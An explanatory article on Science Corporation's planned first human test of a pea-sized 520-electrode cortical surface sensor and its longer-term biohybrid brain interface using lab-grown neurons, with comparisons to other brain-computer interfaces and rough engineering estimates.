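# Science Corporation's planned first human test of a sensor for a living-neuron brain interface

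## What is Science Corporation preparing to test?

Science Corporation is a US company that develops brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that read signals from the nervous system, send signals into it, or both. Its main product is PRIMA, an eye implant. In April 2026, The Next Web's *Science Corp is preparing to place its first brain sensor* outlined the company's first test on a human brain. The company wants to lay a pea-sized sensor with 520 recording electrodes on the surface of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, without pushing anything into the tissue. The patient would be someone who already needs major brain surgery, for example because of a stroke.

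The planned first human test is of a sensor that contains no neurons and can only record signals. Science Corporation ultimately wants to build a biohybrid device, an implant holding living, lab-grown neurons that would grow connections into the patient's brain and carry signals in both directions. Günel, the neurosurgeon in charge, expects to learn from the first test whether the sensor is safe and whether it picks up brain activity.

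News coverage makes it easy to confuse the sensor test with a trial of living neurons. The Next Web's April headline announced the sensor and added that the company was "betting biology will beat electrodes", although the sensor consists of electrodes and has no biological component. The article itself makes clear that the first placement leaves the neurons out. In November, Dina (2026), in *Max Hodak’s brain-computer interface for ‘form vision’ raises $400m*, mentioned "the first human trials" under the subheading "Neurons on a chip", directly after describing the biohybrid programme. A reader would naturally take these for trials of living neurons. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) makes that connection explicitly.

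The sensor is part of the biohybrid programme, so the confusion is understandable. In *Science Appoints Murat Günel, MD, as Medical Director for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Hodak (2026) described the neurosurgeon's job as developing the clinical and surgical side of "our Biohybrid project" and did not mention a separate sensor. The Next Web describes the sensor as a hardware platform to which the company plans to add the biological layer later. But a patient who receives the sensor receives no graft (living neurons placed on or in a host brain), so the test cannot show whether such neurons would survive in a person, connect to anything, or do harm.

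### Neurons, synapses and electrodes

A neuron is a nerve cell that sends "a combination of chemical and electrical signals" (Fortune, 2024). It has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive most incoming signals, and usually one long fibre, the axon, that carries its own signal away.

The electrical part takes place at the cell's outer membrane. A neuron keeps different concentrations of charged atoms on the two sides of this membrane, so at rest its inside is about 70 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) below the fluid around it. This voltage difference is the membrane potential. Signals from other neurons raise or lower it. If it reaches about −55 millivolts, voltage-sensitive pores in the membrane open, sodium rushes in, and the inside of the cell becomes positive for about a millisecond. Potassium then flows out and restores the resting state. Neuroscientists call this event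 an action potential, or a spike, and say that the neuron has fired. The spike travels down the axon. A neuron's spikes are all nearly the same size, so a stronger input generally produces more spikes per second rather than larger ones.

The word "spike" can mislead. In January 2024 Elon Musk announced that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, had implanted its device in its first patient and that early results showed "promising neuron spike detection". Fortune took this to mean that the patient's brain activity had increased. Musk more likely meant that the implant could detect individual firings of neurons, which is what engineers want from it.

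A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another. At most synapses, a very narrow gap separates the two cells. When a spike reaches the end of the first neuron's axon, the axon releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses the gap and binds to the second neuron. Some neurotransmitters, chiefly glutamate in the cortex, make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and others make it less likely. A cortical neuron typically has thousands of synapses, and whether it fires at a given moment depends on the sum of the signals arriving through them. The neurons in a biohybrid device can exchange signals with the brain only if they form working synapses with the neurons already there.

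An electrode here is a small electrical contact that sits outside the cells, so it measures the membrane potential only indirectly. When a neuron fires, currents flow through the surrounding fluid and change the voltage there by perhaps a hundred microvolts (millionths of a volt), about a thousandth of the change inside the cell. This signal fades quickly with distance. In *Biohybrid neural interfaces*, a November 2024 Science Corporation post, Hodak describes the field's central problem as measuring and changing the membrane potential of a neuron that is far away and inside fragile tissue.

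A penetrating electrode, which a surgeon or robot pushes into the brain, can come within about a tenth of a millimetre of a cell body and pick out the spikes of single neurons. A surface electrode rests on the cortex without entering it. The outermost layer of the cortex has few cell bodies, so a surface electrode mostly picks up slower voltage changes that many neurons produce together, largely through the currents at their synapses. The planned sensor is a set of surface electrodes. The Next Web describes its goal only as capturing "meaningful signals", so it is unclear whether the company hopes to record single spikes or the combined activity of many cells.

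In the biohybrid device, electrodes would record the implant's own neurons at close range instead of the patient's neurons at a distance. According to Science Corporation's *Biohybrid*, the company's page on the technology, each neuron in the implant would sit between a tiny light source that makes it fire and an electrode that records it. Good recordings from the 520-electrode sensor would therefore provide little evidence that the biohybrid method works, and poor ones would not rule it out. The sensor also has at most 520 channels (independent paths for recording or stimulation), while the company describes a biohybrid design with hundreds of thousands of light sources and electrodes.

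### From a recording to an action

A BCI that restores movement or speech has to process the signals it records. The best-known example is the implant of Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, who moves a computer cursor by thought. Vance tells his story at length in *The Merge*. In such a system, electrodes pick up voltages, and electronics amplify them and turn them into numbers. Software then reduces the numbers to something simpler, often a count of the spikes on each channel in the last few hundredths of a second.

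The next step is decoding. During a training session the person watches a cursor move towards targets and imagines making the movement, while the software looks for a rule that links the counts to the intended direction. In the simplest version the rule is a weighted sum:

*v* = *w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*n*ₖ

Here *v* is the cursor's speed in one direction, *n*₁ to *n*ₖ are the spike counts on the *k* channels, and the weights *w* come from the training session. A channel whose neurons fire more when the person intends to move right gets a positive weight for rightward speed. The software then computes *v* many times a second and moves the cursor, while the person watches and corrects for errors as they would with an unfamiliar mouse. Practical decoders are usually more elaborate, and a surface recording would provide the strength of slower waves instead of spike counts, but the steps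 are the same.

Implants meant for this sort of use stay in for a long time. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's academic medical centre, describes a woman with motor neuron disease who received a wireless BCI from the company Paradromics in a study called Connect-One. The researchers will follow her for six years. Science Corporation's plan for its sensor covers only the first step, recording. The April outline does not include the patient controlling a cursor or any other device.

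Other BCIs send signals into the nervous system. One of these, PRIMA, uses camera glasses and a chip under the retina to stimulate the eye's remaining cells in people who have lost their central vision. Devices usually stimulate neurons by passing a small current through an electrode, which shifts the membrane potential of nearby neurons until they fire. The biohybrid device would instead use optogenetics, which gives neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein so that light can make them fire.

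### The people

Max Hodak, the chief executive, is a biomedical engineer. He co-founded Neuralink in 2016 and was its president through early 2021, according to *Max Hodak* (Nuwer, 2026). He started Science Corporation in 2021. The company has its headquarters in Alameda, California, and offices in Paris and North Carolina's Research Triangle Park, according to *Science Corporation names Darius Shahida President* (Inside BCI, 2026). The Next Web put its staff at 150 in April.

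Alan Mardinly, a co-founder, leads the biohybrid project. He also came from Neuralink, where he was Director of Biology. He became Science Corporation's Chief Scientific Officer in December 2025, according to the company's announcement, *Science Announces Key Scientific Leadership Appointments; Welcomes New Chief Strategy Officer*. The company's biography, *Alan Mardinly, PhD*, lists a Harvard doctorate on how experience changes synapses, followed by work at Berkeley on stimulating the brain with patterned light. In the division of labour Hodak described in 2024, Mardinly's team produces the cells, and co-founder Yifan Kong's team builds the devices.

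Hodak and Mardinly had worked on a related idea before. On 17 November 2026 the US patent office granted Neuralink a patent on neurons that surgeons would lay on the cortex and that would grow into it. Both men are among the patent's 12 inventors, according to Inside BCI. Neuralink filed the first application in September 2021, after Hodak had left the company.

Murat Günel is the surgeon. Science Corporation announced his appointment as medical director for brain-computer interfaces on 31 March 2026, after he and Hodak had been talking for two years. A few weeks earlier, the company had raised $230 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Neuralink Rival Science Raises $230 Million for Eye Implant* (2026). Günel chairs the Department of Neurosurgery at Yale School of Medicine and is neurosurgeon-in-chief of the Yale New Haven Health System. He studies the development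 of the cortex and the genetics of brain disorders, and has won a medal for work on the brain's blood vessels, which is useful background for a test that may start with stroke patients. He is responsible for designing the surgery for the biohybrid device, which Hodak says needs "a surgical approach that is as sophisticated as the device itself".

He keeps his academic and clinical posts at Yale, so he develops the company's surgical programme while heading a university department that does this kind of surgery. Any committee reviewing the research would have to consider this overlap.

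### Dates so far, and two dates ahead

The timeline below covers the whole company, including PRIMA and fundraising as well as the brain programme. *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant* (Stan, 2026) lists the biohybrid project last among the uses for the newest funding.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Hodak, Mardinly and others found Science Corporation | Science Corporation |
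| 23 November 2024 | The company releases its first paper on a biohybrid implant, an early feasibility study | Science Corporation |
| October 2025 | The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes trial results for PRIMA | The Next Web |
| 10 December 2025 | Mardinly becomes Chief Scientific Officer | Science Corporation |
| 5 March 2026 | The company raises $230 million | Bloomberg |
| 31 March 2026 | Hodak announces Günel's appointment | Hodak |
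| April 2026 | The plan for the 520-electrode sensor becomes public | The Next Web |
| July 2026 | PRIMA wins a CE mark, which allows its sale in 30 European countries | Stan |
| 17 September 2026 | Darius Shahida, the chief strategy officer, also becomes president | Inside BCI |
| 5 October 2026 | The company announces 36-month results for PRIMA | Science Corporation |
| 17 November 2026 | The company announces a further $400 million | Dina |

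This record contains no report of the sensor being placed in a person. The company's list of recent news, which covers September to 17 November 2026, includes no such placement, and Dina wrote on 17 November that the company was still designing its first human trials with Günel.

The only public target date for the sensor test is a loose one. Günel, who would do the operation, called a start in 2027 "optimistic", which suggests that 2027 is the early end of a range. In April he was already in discussions with institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that must approve research on people at US institutions. The company did not intend to seek approval from the US Food and Drug Administration for these first placements.

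Hodak told Bloomberg in mid-November 2026 that he hoped for a first human test of the biohybrid device within 16 months, or by about March 2028. The 16-month figure comes from Inside BCI's summary of the Bloomberg report. He added that the company had picked a first disease, which he did not name. His target is much bolder than the company's earlier statements. Two years before, he had written that biohybrid technology was at a low level of readiness compared with more mature approaches, though he thought its problems "surmountable". The Next Web judged in April 2026 that the idea was still years from validation.

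Even if Günel places the first sensor in January 2027, Hodak's target leaves about 14 months before living neurons go into a patient, and if the sensor slips to late 2027, the gap shrinks to a few months. That would leave little time to collect recordings from several surgical patients and change the design in response. Either the company expects to do much of the preparation for the biohybrid test before the sensor results are in, or at least one of the dates will change.

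## Why connect to the brain with living neurons instead of wires?

Hodak argues for living neurons because wires damage the brain. An electrode has to go into the brain to get close enough to record a single neuron, which destroys tissue, so recording more neurons means destroying more cells. In the 2024 Science Corporation post, he gives the example of destroying 10,000 cells to record from 1,000. He accepts that this could be worthwhile for someone with a serious injury, but says it "really hurts as a scaling characteristic".

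The argument turns on a ratio that neuroengineers sometimes call the butcher number: the cells an implant destroys for each neuron it records. If *b* is that ratio and *N* is the number of neurons recorded, then

cells lost = *b* × *N*

In Hodak's example *b* is 10. A cubic millimetre of human cortex holds very roughly 30,000 neurons. If all the lost cells were neurons, recording from 1,000 neurons would mean losing about a third of a cubic millimetre of cortex, and recording from a million would mean losing about a third of a cubic centimetre, all in the region the implant is meant to serve. So the argument is weak against today's implants but much stronger against the ones Hodak has in mind, which would reach hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons.

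The figure of ten is only illustrative, and engineers can lower the ratio by using thinner electrodes, which destroy less tissue, or by putting several recording contacts on one shaft. Hodak replies that electrodes work poorly below a certain size. A smaller contact has a higher electrical impedance, which adds noise. This limits how thin an electrode can be, but engineers can still add contacts along its length.

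Recording from outside the skull would avoid the damage. Hodak expects useful products from ultrasound and other non-invasive methods, but doubts that they will ever exchange signals with huge numbers of individual neurons. His alternative is to start with neurons inside the implant and let only their fibres grow into the brain. By his account, the first patient to receive a purpose-built BCI, in 1996, got a small glass cone containing chemicals that encouraged the patient's own neurons to grow into it, towards a wire. Science Corporation also plans to grow the connection, but in the opposite direction, from the implant into the brain.

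### What a penetrating electrode does to the brain

Small blood vessels run throughout the cortex, so inserting even a thin electrode tears some of them. The leaking blood carries proteins and immune cells that the brain's vessels normally keep away from neurons. Within hours, the brain's own immune cells, called microglia, gather at the electrode and release inflammatory chemicals. Over the following weeks, support cells called astrocytes form a dense scar around it. The scar pushes neurons farther from the electrode and can weaken the signals that reach it. Some nearby neurons die, and others lose connections. The injury may also continue after surgery, because the brain moves slightly with every heartbeat and breath and rubs against a stiff electrode.

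The scar and the worst loss of neurons fall within the short range over which an electrode can pick out single neurons. Recordings often weaken over months and years, and the hardware can also fail when insulation cracks or connectors break.

But a severe decline doesn't always happen, at least over two years. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement. In summer 2023, surgeons at the University of California, Davis, placed four arrays in the part of his cortex that controls speech. Each array is a grid of 64 stiff silicon needles, 1.5 millimetres long. More than 19 months later, over 90% of the electrodes on each array could still detect neurons firing at least twice a second.

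The team also checked whether the signals kept the same meaning. For each day, they measured how much the activity on every electrode changed when the man went from resting to speaking. They then compared the days by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns match and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity stayed above 0.6 on three of the four arrays, even for days more than 18 months apart. The fourth array had never responded much to speech. So the pattern drifted, but software could track the changes.

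The longest recordings from a comparable new device come from animals. In October, Paradromics (2026) announced that its electrodes had recorded stable signals for more than four years in two sheep. In six other sheep with the company's full system, spikes have stood out equally well from the background noise for nearly two years. Two sheep are too few to show how often such implants fail. The butcher number also remains unknown, because neither the sheep results nor the UC Davis recordings include a count of the neurons that died, and an implant can keep recording well from the survivors.

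### What wired implants can already do

Cassella (2026) profiles Casey Harrell, the man in the UC Davis study, in *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice*. Before the implant, he could type about 6 words per minute with a head-controlled mouse. With the implant, he averaged 56 words per minute over 183,060 sentences. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, and he kept a full-time job.

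Card and colleagues asked him to rate the sentences strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as a mistake. The system got 53% of them right at once. He corrected another 13% on screen and called 26% mostly correct, which leaves about 8% wrong. The study also reports above 99% of words correct, but in tests where he repeated sentences shown on a screen. He reached that accuracy while trying to speak aloud, at about 31 words per minute. When he mouthed the words silently, he managed about 50 words per minute with 96.5% accuracy. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* puts natural conversation at 160 words per minute.

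The system is also cumbersome. Wires run through Harrell's skin to a cart of computers, and carers need about 20 minutes each day to set it up.

Neuralink has reported a higher speed over a much shorter period. On 28 October 2026 it announced that a participant with ALS had reached 75 words per minute in the first week of use, with 5.8% of words wrong, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). Neuralink did not say what task the participant was doing. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, points out that 75 could be a peak or an average. Harrell's 56 is an average over nearly two years of conversation, so the two numbers do not show which implant is better.

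Paradromics has so far shown free conversation with a fully implanted, wireless device. Its first participant, the Michigan woman in the Connect-One study, received the implant in June. Paradromics (2026) reported that by September she was answering open-ended questions and talking to her grandchildren by phone. The company quotes two of her sentences that the system decoded without a mistake, but that is too few to establish an error rate.

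Other work at UC Davis skips the text and turns brain signals directly into sound, which can preserve tone and pitch. A 58-year-old former singer with ALS used such a system to sing a scale, according to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026). The newspaper reports a delay of 10 milliseconds and says listeners could understand 94% of words after the researchers reanalysed their data. Outside experts wanted to see real-time tests.

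Results for computer control are at least as strong. Researchers usually measure cursor control in bits per second. The user selects squares on a grid, and a correct choice among *N* squares carries about log₂ *N* bits. On a grid of 196 squares, that is 7.6 bits, so Harrell's rate of 2.9 bits per second is about one correct choice every 2.6 seconds. Several Neuralink participants have exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second typical of able-bodied people using a mouse, and one passed 10 within his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

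A brain implant also has to compete with cheaper tools. On the fine grid, Harrell was much faster with his implant than with an eye tracker, which gave him 0.8 bits per second. On a grid with 36 larger squares, he was faster with the eye tracker, reaching 2.6 bits per second compared with 1.7 with the implant.

### How much of this is software?

Every 20 milliseconds, the system measures how often the voltage on each of the 256 electrodes in Harrell's brain crosses a threshold, which indicates spikes, and how much power the signal has in the frequency range where spikes occur. A neural network turns these 512 numbers, two per electrode, into probabilities for the 39 basic sounds of English, plus silence. Language models then search a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the sequence that best fits both the sounds and ordinary English.

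The language models fix many small errors, but the remaining ones can come out as fluent English, so a listener can't tell that the system guessed. One sentence that Harrell rated mostly correct read "he was also creating a video game for killer whales".

Better software has improved results without any new electrodes. During the study, Card and colleagues replaced their speech decoder with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and word accuracy in the screen tests reached 99.2%. A new cursor decoder cut the time Harrell needed to gain control each day from 2 minutes to 48 seconds. The software also retrains itself in the background as his brain signals drift. Harrell also switched from trying to speak aloud to mouthing words silently because it was less tiring, and his speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words per minute.

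A comparison with earlier work supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In 2022 a Stanford surgeon gave Pat Bennett, who also has ALS, four small sensors, and Stanford Medicine (2023) reported that she reached 62 words per minute after four months. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, the system got 23.8% of words wrong. Harrell also has four arrays, and his error rate in tests is now below 1%, at a slower speed. Software explains part of the difference, but placement may too, because Bennett's surgeon split the sensors between two regions, whereas all of Harrell's arrays are in the speech motor cortex. Card and colleagues also list low channel counts among the weaknesses of earlier systems. More channels help, but where they are and how the software uses them can matter as much.

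### Gentler ways to place electrodes

Living neurons are one way to reduce the damage from penetrating electrodes. Companies are already testing three others in people.

Neuralink's surgical robot inserts polymer threads that are thinner than a hair and bend as the brain moves. The threads still penetrate the cortex and can record individual neurons, but they may not stay in place. In Arbaugh, the first participant, many threads pulled out of the brain after surgery, and only 10–15% of the electrodes kept working, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. In the second participant, about 400 of 1,024 electrodes worked.

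Arbaugh could still control a cursor well after losing most of his electrodes. He set a personal record of 9.51 bits per second with about 15% of them active, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* He was using roughly 150 electrodes, fewer than Harrell has, but his speed was more than three times Harrell's. The two tests differed, but the figures suggest that cursor control does not need more channels. Despite the setback, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink in November 2026 to start a pivotal trial, the kind of larger study that a company needs before it can apply to sell a device.

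**Surface electrodes.** An electrode on top of the cortex avoids the needle wound but loses most of the detail about individual neurons. Even so, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used surface electrodes in 2023 to decode 78 words per minute from a woman with severe paralysis, slightly faster than Neuralink's new result. But the system's vocabulary was limited to 1,024 words.

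Surface recordings can also last. The review *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a person with ALS who gave six spoken commands through surface electrodes for three months without recalibration, and another who used an implant at home for about seven years through simple clicks, which are far slower than decoded speech. Precision Neuroscience, which makes a thin surface array, now plans a fully implantable version for people with ALS, according to ALS News Today's *ALS Nexus 2026* (2026).

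Surface electrodes can send signals as well as record them. The German company Cortec placed them in a stroke patient to stimulate the brain and support recovery of movement. The patient then used the same implant to control a computer, as Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*. All this is encouraging for the planned sensor, but it casts some doubt on the claim that Science Corporation must add neurons to make a useful product.

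Synchron's Stentrode is a mesh tube with electrodes that sits in a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. A surgeon threads it there through the jugular vein in the neck, without opening the skull. Ten people have received the first version, and one has used it for more than five years, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 in *融资3.45亿美元后，最“微创”的脑机Synchron卡在引线上* (2026).

A blood vessel's wall separates the Stentrode's electrodes from the brain, and the device can reach only regions next to a suitable vessel. Its usable signal extends to about 233 hertz (cycles per second) on average. Card and colleagues look for spikes, the signals of individual neurons firing, between 250 and 5,000 hertz, so the Stentrode misses almost all of that range.

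An implant that requires a gentler operation can still have hardware problems. In June, Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) described Synchron's preparations for its decisive study. On 12 November, Synchron paused enrollment for the second version of its implant because of a problem with the lead, the cable between the electrodes and the electronics in the body. The company had found no safety hazard, and the FDA had not ordered the pause.

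### Which uses need more channels?

The strongest reason to doubt the value of more channels is that people may produce information slowly. In work discussed in a Paradromics article on the future of BCIs, Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour, from typing to talking, conveys only about 10 bits per second, however much information the senses take in. If the estimate is right, an implant that reads out what someone wants to say or click needs only enough channels to capture a fairly slow stream, and adding more soon stops helping.

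A rough calculation for speech gives a similar answer. English carries about one bit per letter in context, so Harrell's 56 words per minute come to about 5 bits per second. Natural conversation carries about 15, so he already communicates at a third of that rate with 256 electrodes. Reaching the full rate may take more channels, but probably only hundreds or a few thousand, which wires can supply.

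Other obstacles look more pressing. Card and colleagues list the limits of their study as the single participant, the wires through the skin, the bulky equipment, the daily setup and the lower accuracy in real conversation. Alexander finds that the more advanced companies now focus on long-term safety, effectiveness and everyday usability. Stephen Ryu, a neurosurgeon and the chief medical officer of Paradromics, considers durability itself a safety issue, because replacing a worn-out implant means another brain operation.

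Moving a whole limb may require a higher data rate. The Paradromics article puts the coordination of the body's joints at 465 bits per second, far above the 10 bits per second of deliberate behaviour. The company sells a high-data-rate implant, so it has a reason to favour large numbers. In its own benchmark, *Think Fast*, the implant reached a little over 200 bits per second in sheep listening to tones. By these figures, one wired implant falls short of full joint control. But a surgeon could place several, and a robotic arm can calculate much of the coordination from where the user wants the hand to go.

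Very high channel counts make most sense for sending information into the brain. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and a few hundred electrodes could only coarsely replace their signals. The same is true of detailed touch. Hodak's largest ambition is a connection with as much capacity as the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain, which has roughly 200 million fibres. If every electrode destroyed even a few cells, wires could not provide anything near that capacity. But no patient is known to need such a connection, and Zheng and Meister's estimate suggests that people could not deliberately use most of it.

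The company therefore has little reason to replace wires with neurons for restoring speech and computer control, the uses with the best evidence. It has more reason to do so for detailed artificial sight or touch. Hodak also argues that living neurons could release particular neurotransmitters, such as dopamine, into the circuits they join, which an ordinary electrode cannot do. That advantage would not depend on channel count.

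## How is the biohybrid device meant to work?

Hodak models the biohybrid device on a nerve. Information enters and leaves the brain through a small number of bundles of nerve fibers, including the optic nerve, one of the twelve pairs of cranial nerves. In a podcast interview with the Stanford neuroscientist David Eagleman (2025), *What's the future of connecting our tech to our brains?*, Hodak described wondering whether he could add a thirteenth, with a USB-C port at the far end instead of an eye or a set of muscles.

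The company would build this nerve by loading engineered neurons into an electronic device in the laboratory. Each neuron would sit between a recording electrode and a microLED, a microscopic light source. A surgeon would then place the loaded device against the brain, and over the following weeks the neurons' fibres would grow into the cortex. Hodak says no electronic or mechanical part would enter the tissue.

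### One signal out, one signal in

To send a signal to the brain, the device switches on the microLED beside one of its neurons for a few thousandths of a second, and the light makes that neuron fire. The electrical signal travels along the neuron's axon, out of the device and into the cortex, where synapses pass it to brain cells. A single synapse rarely makes a cortical neuron fire, so the device would usually have to light many of its neurons in a pattern to have a clear effect.

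When the device reads brain activity, signals travel the other way, from brain cells to the device's neurons. Brain cells form synapses on the dendrites of a neuron in the device. When enough of them are active at once, that neuron fires, and the electrode beside it detects the spike. In the talk abstract *Towards High Bandwidth Biohybrid Neural Interfaces*, Mardinly calls the engineered neurons an "interface layer" between the brain and the electronics.

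Reading from the brain is harder to interpret than writing to it. The electrode detects only whether the device's neuron fired, which depends on all of that neuron's inputs together, so no channel corresponds to a particular brain cell. Inputs too weak to trigger a spike go undetected. Some spikes may not reflect brain activity, since neurons in a graft can fire spontaneously and connect to each other. Software would have to learn what each neuron's firing means, much as a cursor decoder does now.

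The device may also be able to influence more distant regions of the brain than it can read, because an axon can run for centimetres while a cortical neuron's dendrites seldom extend more than a millimetre or two. Reading those distant regions would require the brain's own axons to grow towards the implant.

Neuralink's patented version uses light for both jobs. According to Inside BCI, the grafted cells glow when active and a camera above them records the glow, although the patent also covers cells tethered to electrodes. A camera can record many cells without a wire to each, but the usual fluorescent markers keep glowing for tenths of a second after a spike, which blurs the timing, whereas an electrode can time each spike to within a millisecond.

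### How light makes a neuron fire

The gene the company would give its neurons codes for a light-gated ion channel, a protein that forms a pore in the cell membrane and opens when light hits it. The best-known of these proteins, the channelrhodopsins, come from single-celled green algae, which use them to steer towards or away from light.

The protein chain crosses the membrane seven times and holds a small molecule called retinal, a relative of vitamin A. When retinal absorbs blue light, one of its bonds twists and the molecule changes shape. That forces the surrounding protein into a new shape too, which opens the pore. Positively charged atoms, mainly sodium, then flow into the cell. The current is roughly

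*I* = *n* × *g* × (*V* − *E*)

where *n* is the number of open pores, *g* is the conductance of one pore, *V* is the membrane potential and *E* is the voltage at which the flow would stop, close to zero for these channels. In a resting neuron *V* is well below *E*, so the current flows inwards and raises the voltage until the neuron reaches its threshold and fires an ordinary spike. The light only starts the process.

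Each pore passes only a few quadrillionths of an ampere, so a neuron needs about a hundred thousand of them open at once to fire. A cell that makes too little of the protein will not fire in response to light, however well it has connected to the brain. The pores typically take ten milliseconds or more to close after the light goes off, which limits most such neurons to tens of light-driven spikes per second.

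Optogenetics usually requires researchers to put the gene into the subject's own brain cells. The probes in Carnegie Mellon University's *Inventive Design Illuminates Neurons Deep in the Brain*, which carry small light sources into the tissue to stimulate nearby neurons, also require this. In the biohybrid device, only the added neurons need the gene, so the company can insert it and check that it works before surgery.

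Hodak wants to stimulate neurons with light and record from them with electrodes to reduce interference. Electrical stimulation sends a large voltage through the same fluid in which a neighbouring electrode measures a tiny one, and this can leave the amplifiers unable to record for a while. Light avoids most of that problem, so he expects the device to read and write at the same time. But light falling on metal can create a false electrical signal, and each microLED needs a drive current that flows very close to a sensitive electrode. The remaining interference has to be measured. The company's published mouse study, *Optogenetic stimulation of a cortical biohybrid implant guides goal directed behavior* (Brown, Zappitelli and colleagues, 2024), could not measure it because the implant contained neither microLEDs nor electrodes. A single external LED lit all the implant's neurons together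 through an optical fibre.

Other researchers have used light to stimulate and record from lab-grown neurons simultaneously in a dish, as *Development of optically controlled “living electrodes”* (2021) reports. In rat cortex, they demonstrated only the recording.

Light can also spill onto the wrong cell. When Eagleman suggested that each neuron would have its own light and electrode, Hodak said the match was close but "not quite exactly one to one".

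### Why the cell bodies stay behind

The largest electrical currents of a spike flow around the cell body and the start of the axon. Science Corporation can fix that part of each neuron next to an electrode before surgery and let only the dendrites and the rest of the axon extend out of the device.

Distance matters a great deal here. In the simplest model, a current *I* that leaves a small source in a fluid of conductivity *σ* produces a voltage

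*V* = *I* / (4π*σr*)

at distance *r*. An electrode 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) from the source therefore picks up ten times the voltage of one 100 micrometres away. The real difference should be larger, since current also returns to the cell nearby and cancels more of the signal at a distance. A snug compartment around the cell would help further by slowing the escape of current into the surrounding fluid.

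Strong signals save power because they can be read with noisier amplifiers, which need less power. Halving an amplifier's own noise takes about four times the power, so if the signal is ten times larger, the designer can accept ten times the noise and, at best, cut the power a hundredfold. If each amplifier in a wired implant used five microwatts, 200,000 of them would use one watt, enough to overheat the tissue under a small device. At a hundredth of the power, they would use 10 milliwatts. Science Corporation's 2024 post claims that good signals allow smaller amplifiers and lower power. The reasoning is sound, but the post gives no measurements.

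The claim also leaves out the power used by the microLEDs. Proteins of this kind often need about a milliwatt of light per square millimetre, which is a tenth of a microwatt on a cell 10 micrometres across. If 200,000 microLEDs were each on for a fifth of the time, the cells would receive about 4 milliwatts of light on average. MicroLEDs this small waste most of their electricity. At an assumed 5% efficiency, they would use 80 milliwatts, nearly all of which would become heat. That is eight times the figure for the amplifiers, and it assumes that all the light reaches its target. More sensitive proteins or lighting fewer neurons at a time would reduce the power needed.

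Recording 200,000 channels at 20,000 samples a second, with 10 bits per sample, would generate 40 gigabits of data every second. An implant could hardly send that much wirelessly, so it would have to detect the spikes on the chip and transmit only which neuron fired and when.

### Neurons that release different transmitters

A stimulating electrode excites whatever lies near it, including axons passing through. A neuron in the device would act only where it has formed synapses, and only with the transmitters its type releases. In a 2024 post, Hodak imagines one implant with some neurons that release glutamate, some dopamine and some acetylcholine. The device would control which transmitter is released by switching on particular microLEDs.

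These chemicals have different effects. Glutamate acts on the receiving cell within about a millisecond, so it suits fast, detailed signals such as those for sight or touch. Dopamine affects movement and learning, mostly through slower receptors that change how cells respond to other inputs over seconds or longer. Acetylcholine can act quickly or slowly, and in the cortex it contributes to attention. An implant that used dopamine neurons would work more like a very precise drug than a data link, and might be useful with far fewer than a million cells.

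The idea of acting on the brain through synapses is older than the company. Serruya, Harris and colleagues (2017) proposed a similar combination of living neurons, biomaterials and electronic or optical devices in *Engineered Axonal Tracts as “Living Electrodes” for Synaptic-Based Modulation of Neural Circuitry*. Science Corporation has not yet published a test of the implant with mixed neuron types. The neurons in its mouse study came from embryonic cortex at a stage when nearly all of them should release glutamate.

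A mixed implant would also have to keep track of which cell type sits beside each light, and the axons would have to reach the right targets. Much of the brain's dopamine acts on the striatum, a structure well below the cortex, so dopamine neurons at the surface would have to either send axons a long way down or do something useful in the cortex itself.

### What a billion synapses would be worth

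Science Corporation states that a million embedded neurons could form a billion synapses with the brain, or 1,000 per neuron. This is a cautious estimate for a healthy, mature cortical cell, but it is unknown whether neurons in an implant would form as many. When Eagleman proposed 10,000 per cell, Hodak replied that synapses were "tough to count". Some of the synapses would also connect the implant's neurons to each other rather than to the brain.

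Even if the full billion synapses formed, they would not provide a billion independent channels. When a neuron fires, the same spike travels down every branch of its axon, so the device cannot send different messages to different synapses of the same neuron. Individual synapses vary in strength and sometimes fail to release their transmitter, so the receiving cells respond differently, but the device cannot control that variation. For reading, each neuron combines the signals from its thousand incoming synapses into one train of spikes, and the electrode can recover only the information in that train.

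The company defines channel count as the number of neurons or brain regions that a device can stimulate or record at once, and calls it the upper limit on information flow. By that definition, the limit for writing is the number of neurons or the number of separate light sources, whichever is smaller. A million neurons over 200,000 microLEDs would give at most 200,000 channels, with about five neurons firing together on each.

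A rough ceiling for the data rate follows from this. Suppose a neuron fires five times a second on average, and the timing of each spike matters to within 10 milliseconds. Each 10-millisecond interval then has a 5% chance of containing a spike. The information in one interval is

*H* = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

or about 29 bits per second. A million neurons, each with its own channel and all firing independently, could carry 29 million bits per second. Counting synapses instead would inflate the figure a thousandfold. The true rate would be lower than 29 million, because neurons that share inputs tend to fire together.

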